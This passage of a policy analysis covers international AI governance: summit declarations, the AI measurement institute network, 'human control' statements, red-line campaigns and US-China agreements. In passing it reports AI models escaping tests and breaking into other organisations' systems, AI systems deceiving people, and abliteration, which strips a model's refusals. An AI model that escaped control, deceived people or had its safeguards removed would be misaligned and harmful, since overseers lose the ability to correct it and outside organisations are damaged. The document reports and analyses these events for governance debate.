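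Other forums moved in the same direction. Kraus points out that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". Leading AI companies signed an accord at the 2024 Munich Security Conference to limit AI's risks to elections, but it expired at the end of that year and nobody replaced it at the next conference. Kraus attributes much of the shift to the Trump administration, but notes that France began planning its summit around economic opportunity before Trump won the 2024 election.

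### Why the United States and Britain stayed out in Paris

Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration from France's AI Action Summit for apparently opposite reasons. A British spokesperson told the BBC that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The United States declined to explain its decision, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that American officials disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

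Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris supports the CSIS account. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and wanted pro-growth policies to take priority over safety. The signatories of the statement his government rejected committed to setting up the UN's dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

Britain's explanation is harder to accept. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. But a British trade association for AI businesses welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

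A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no more on national security than the Paris text and was no clearer about global governance. Britain's stated objection to the Paris text therefore applied to this one too. The main difference was that the United States had now signed. This doesn't prove that Britain followed Washington in 2025, since it may simply not have wanted to refuse two summit texts in a row, but it makes Britain's denial less convincing.

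Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, like the United States and Britain, were among the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the Paris list. Some critics did not side with Washington. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it considered the text too vague, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

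### Why everyone could sign in New Delhi

Indian officials wrote a text with no binding commitments. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, often followed by "non-binding". Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses and a handbook on training workers. They also promise to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty", a principle China had included in its own AI programme in 2023.

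Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that this wording allowed the United States to sign, and that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The Paris statement was not legally binding either, so the absence of obligations only partly explains why the United States signed. The New Delhi text also left out the UN bodies, gender equality and linguistic diversity. It praised "industry-led voluntary measures", which closely matches American policy.

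The American delegation did not soften its position to get this agreement. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. This is a serious argument, since a small company in Kenya can't afford safety tests as easily as Google can. But it applies to badly designed rules, and a rule covering only the few companies that train frontier models would not affect the Kenyan company.

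Endorsing a text like this required just as little of China, since officials can do that without sending anyone to argue over it. TIME reports that the country was all but absent from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year.

More countries joined the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) lists 86 countries and two organisations on the day the declaration came out, which was a day later than expected, according to Fortune. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) called the declaration a bold start with "gaping silences". Those omissions probably help explain why so many governments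 could sign.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out the government's plans. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore a stated aim again, although the word "use" leaves open whether governments will discuss how companies develop frontier models.

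The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reports, although some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because the meetings produced so few results and the UN was setting up its own process. The Geneva summit will come a month after the second session of the UN's Global Dialogue in New York. If governments want the summit to add anything, they could take up the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul but did not deliver in Paris.

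### The network of AI safety institutes

Engineers from rival countries might cooperate on measurements even when their leaders disagree about policy. The network of AI safety institutes is a good test of this idea because its members meet to compare methods and results, and don't need to agree on a political text.

The ten countries and the EU that endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration also said they aimed to form a network of AI safety institutes to share information about models, monitor accidents and make their tests compatible. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had supported the plan in Seoul but were not founding members, while Kenya joined without having been part of the Seoul announcement.

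In a modest first pilot, several of the institutes tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. For example, two institutes may report different scores for the same model if one gives it three attempts at a question and the other gives it one. In 2025 the institutes tested models in ten languages, then tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

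This work survived the change of administration in Washington, though under different names. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Later in 2025 the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kraus notes that the American centre also gained the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Brookings reported in March 2026 that the centre was still convening the network.

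The network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may have helped keep the United States in, since an administration that dislikes talk of safety can still support better measurement. But a body devoted to measurement has less reason to say when a result is bad enough to stop a release. The members' governments would have to decide that, and they have not agreed on a threshold.

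Membership in the network also did not stop the Trump administration from blocking the British institute's early access to American models. Two founding members could compare methods while one kept the other from the systems that most needed testing. Technical cooperation continued on models that anyone could download, but not on those with commercial and military value.

China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CnAISDA, its counterpart to the institutes, did not exist when the network first met, and China had also not signed the Seoul texts on which the network was based. The members also have good reason not to share weapons-related tests with a rival government.

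That concern hardly applies to the first joint test, because Llama's weights were public and a Chinese laboratory could have run the same general-knowledge questions and compared its scores. The network could publish more of its ordinary tests, so that outsiders, including China, could repeat them without joining, and share the dangerous ones only among its members. Britain also has another route through its official dialogue on AI with China, first held in 2025.

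### How "human control" moved between forums

The idea that AI must stay under human control has appeared at far more forums than any proposal for a specific test. China included it in its ethical norms in 2021. Governments at Bletchley listed "appropriate human oversight" among the matters to address. Ministers at Seoul warned more specifically of models that might evade oversight through deception or "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission".

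That last phrase closely resembles a red line that IDAIS scientists had proposed in Beijing two months earlier, that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The ministers also shared two of the scientists' other concerns, AI deception and AI help with weapons. The scientists may have influenced the ministers, plausibly through Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS who led the scientific report published for the Seoul summit.

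METR is also a possible source, and a simpler one. Its researchers had been using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, and British and American officials knew their work. Bengio or an official might have brought the words "explicit human approval" from Beijing, or a drafter might have chosen them independently. The case for IDAIS's influence is stronger than most, but it remains unproven without a draft or a witness. If the phrase did come from IDAIS, Chinese scientists helped write an idea that appeared in a statement their own government did not endorse.

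Human control then disappeared from the summit texts. Governments at the Paris summit called for "human-centric" AI, and those at the New Delhi summit called for AI that serves humanity, but neither phrase requires that people be able to stop an AI system.

It returned in September 2026, after AI models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for three things:

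- companies to test models before release, on a mandatory basis, and to give independent evaluators enough access
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents
- UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold

Twenty-two people signed the leaders' statement at its launch on 21 September, three of them foreign ministers. They represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China. In The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), news agency AFP described the leaders as urging binding safety measures.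 Their statement is not binding, and mandatory testing would need national laws.

Some of these governments took the idea further in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine governments and nine companies as signatories. France, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone signed, although none of them had been on the September list at its launch. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. (The host published the same text as a "call", in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).)

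The November declaration describes human control in terms an engineer could check. Developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down a model, including while it is still in training or in use only inside the company. That matters because a model can do damage before its release, as shown by the breach at Hugging Face, which signed the declaration. The participants also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

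The signatories were more cautious about testing than the leaders had been in September. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, terms under which a company could decline a test. The participants recognised the value of better incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Norway, Finland, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed the firm version in September and the softer one in November, when companies were also signing.

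The November declaration offers a way for a norm to reach American companies without their government's agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing signed, but three of the largest American developers did. If OpenAI left out a shutdown mechanism, the French or British government could cite its promise to include one, and might later require one by law. Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese companies did not sign, so those governments would have less to cite against OpenAI's main competitors.

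### Do the signatories mean the same thing by it?

"Control" can mean an engineer's control over a machine, a soldier's over a weapon, or a government's over everyone who uses AI. Governments that agree on the wording can mean any of these.

A chatbot that accurately answers questions about a subject the Chinese Communist Party has banned would satisfy the shutdown promise in the November declaration if its engineers could correct it or switch it off whenever they liked. China's internet regulator would still regard it as out of control because it doesn't obey the state's rules on content. A surveillance system that follows every instruction from the police is completely under its operators' control, but it could still help to imprison someone for a peaceful protest.

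The September statement avoids this disagreement. Its signatories said that states must develop and use AI in line with international law, but they did not mention human rights or democracy, so Norway and the United Arab Emirates could both sign. The two countries probably agree that a model should not break into a hospital's computers by itself, which is useful, but the statement does not require them to agree on what a government may do with a model that works as intended.

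On the American side, Kratsios rejects "centralized control" of AI and fears that tools adopted in the name of safety could serve "tyrannical control". He could consistently want every AI system to obey its human operator and still oppose any international body that supervises the operators. The September statement combined human control with international oversight by following its sentence on human control with a request for a new institution. That combination probably explains the American absence better than any doubt about whether people should control machines.

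China's absence is more puzzling. President Xi used nearly the same words about human control when he met Trump in Shenzhen two months later, so the wording cannot have been the obstacle. Beijing may have disliked the demand that outside evaluators get sufficient access to companies' models. It may also have seen little reason to join an initiative led by Norway and Finland when it had just founded WAICO. Neither explanation is confirmed.

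Open-weight models are a problem for every definition because nobody controls all the copies. In November the companies promised shutdown mechanisms only for model operations "within their control", which leaves out copies on other people's computers. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but promised no specific step against it. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both release open-weight models, could sign this without changing their business, though a stricter promise might have required them to stop releasing those models.

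### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, or outright bans, by the end of 2026, with a robust means of enforcing it. The call warned that some advanced systems had already deceived people while gaining more freedom to act. More than 200 prominent people supported it, including the scientists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

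By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines, and with less than four weeks left they were almost certain to miss the deadline. The four summit declarations and the September and November statements contain no list of forbidden uses or abilities. The September statement came closest with its "capability thresholds", but crossing one would lead states to meet for talks and would not break a rule, as crossing a red line would.

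The United States and China have both accepted only one prohibition, which is on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed it in 2024, ten months before Ressa's announcement, so the campaign cannot have prompted them.

The deadline was always ambitious. The Biological Weapons Convention took about three years to negotiate, even though it included no system of inspection. Red lines for AI are also hard to draw. For example, a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval would be difficult to apply to a company where AI already writes most of the code. An engineer could approve a thousand changes a day without reading them, and the company would still formally have human approval. Negotiators would have to specify how much the engineer must understand, and inspectors would need a way to check.

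The campaign may still have had some effect. The September leaders wrote about thresholds, verification and an international institution, all of which supporters of red lines had wanted. But IDAIS had asked for similar things in 2024, and the break-ins of summer 2026 gave governments an urgent reason of their own. No public evidence shows how much each of these mattered.

### Where the two powers agree and where they don't

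| Issue | What the United States and China have agreed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Words: humans must keep control (2024) | Neither planned to give the decision to AI, and nobody has to allow inspections |
| Catastrophic harm from AI | Words: such harm is possible (Bletchley, 2023) | The text imposed no duty; neither government insisted on repeating it in New Delhi |
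| Trustworthy AI and wider access | Words: voluntary cooperation (New Delhi, 2026) | Each can offer its own technology as the way to achieve this |
| AI incidents | A mechanism: a channel and an official dialogue (2026) | Each can be hurt by an accident or an attack that the other did not intend |
| Other military decisions | No published agreement; only American officials have described one | Both armed forces want the speed of automation, and software is hard to inspect |
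| Shared tests of frontier models | Nothing | Tests can reveal a model's strengths and how to misuse it |
| Red lines for developers | Nothing beyond nuclear launch | Each fears that the other would secretly continue |
| An international institution with authority over AI | Nothing | Washington rejects one, while Beijing favours the UN and founded WAICO |
| Access to advanced chips | Nothing | The United States treats its lead as a security interest, and China sees the limits as obstruction |

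The incident channel needs very little trust. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident, and could say so without revealing how the model worked or slowing any developer down. Beijing would have the same interest if the positions were reversed. A government that is ahead has less to gain from a shared test, because it may reveal more than it learns.

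Most of the remaining disputes, unlike the agreements, involve commitments that would need to be verified. A country can count missile silos by satellite, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a model for weather forecasts or for cyberattacks. Without verification, a government that kept its promise would have to trust that its rival had done the same. Scientists could help more by working on this problem than by issuing another statement of principles. For example, they could find a way to confirm how much computing power a training run used without exposing the model.

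Some disagreements would remain even if verification worked perfectly. American officials oppose a global AI authority on principle, and better verification tools would not change their minds. The dispute over chips has even less to do with trust, because China wants the chips, the United States wants to keep its advantage, and both governments understand this.

The agreements have hardly been tested. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons has not required either country to give anything up so far, and the incident channel is only months old. The first serious accident will show more about how well the channel works than the next declaration will. A government that used it to admit an embarrassing failure, when it could have kept quiet, would be accepting a real disadvantage to uphold a shared norm.
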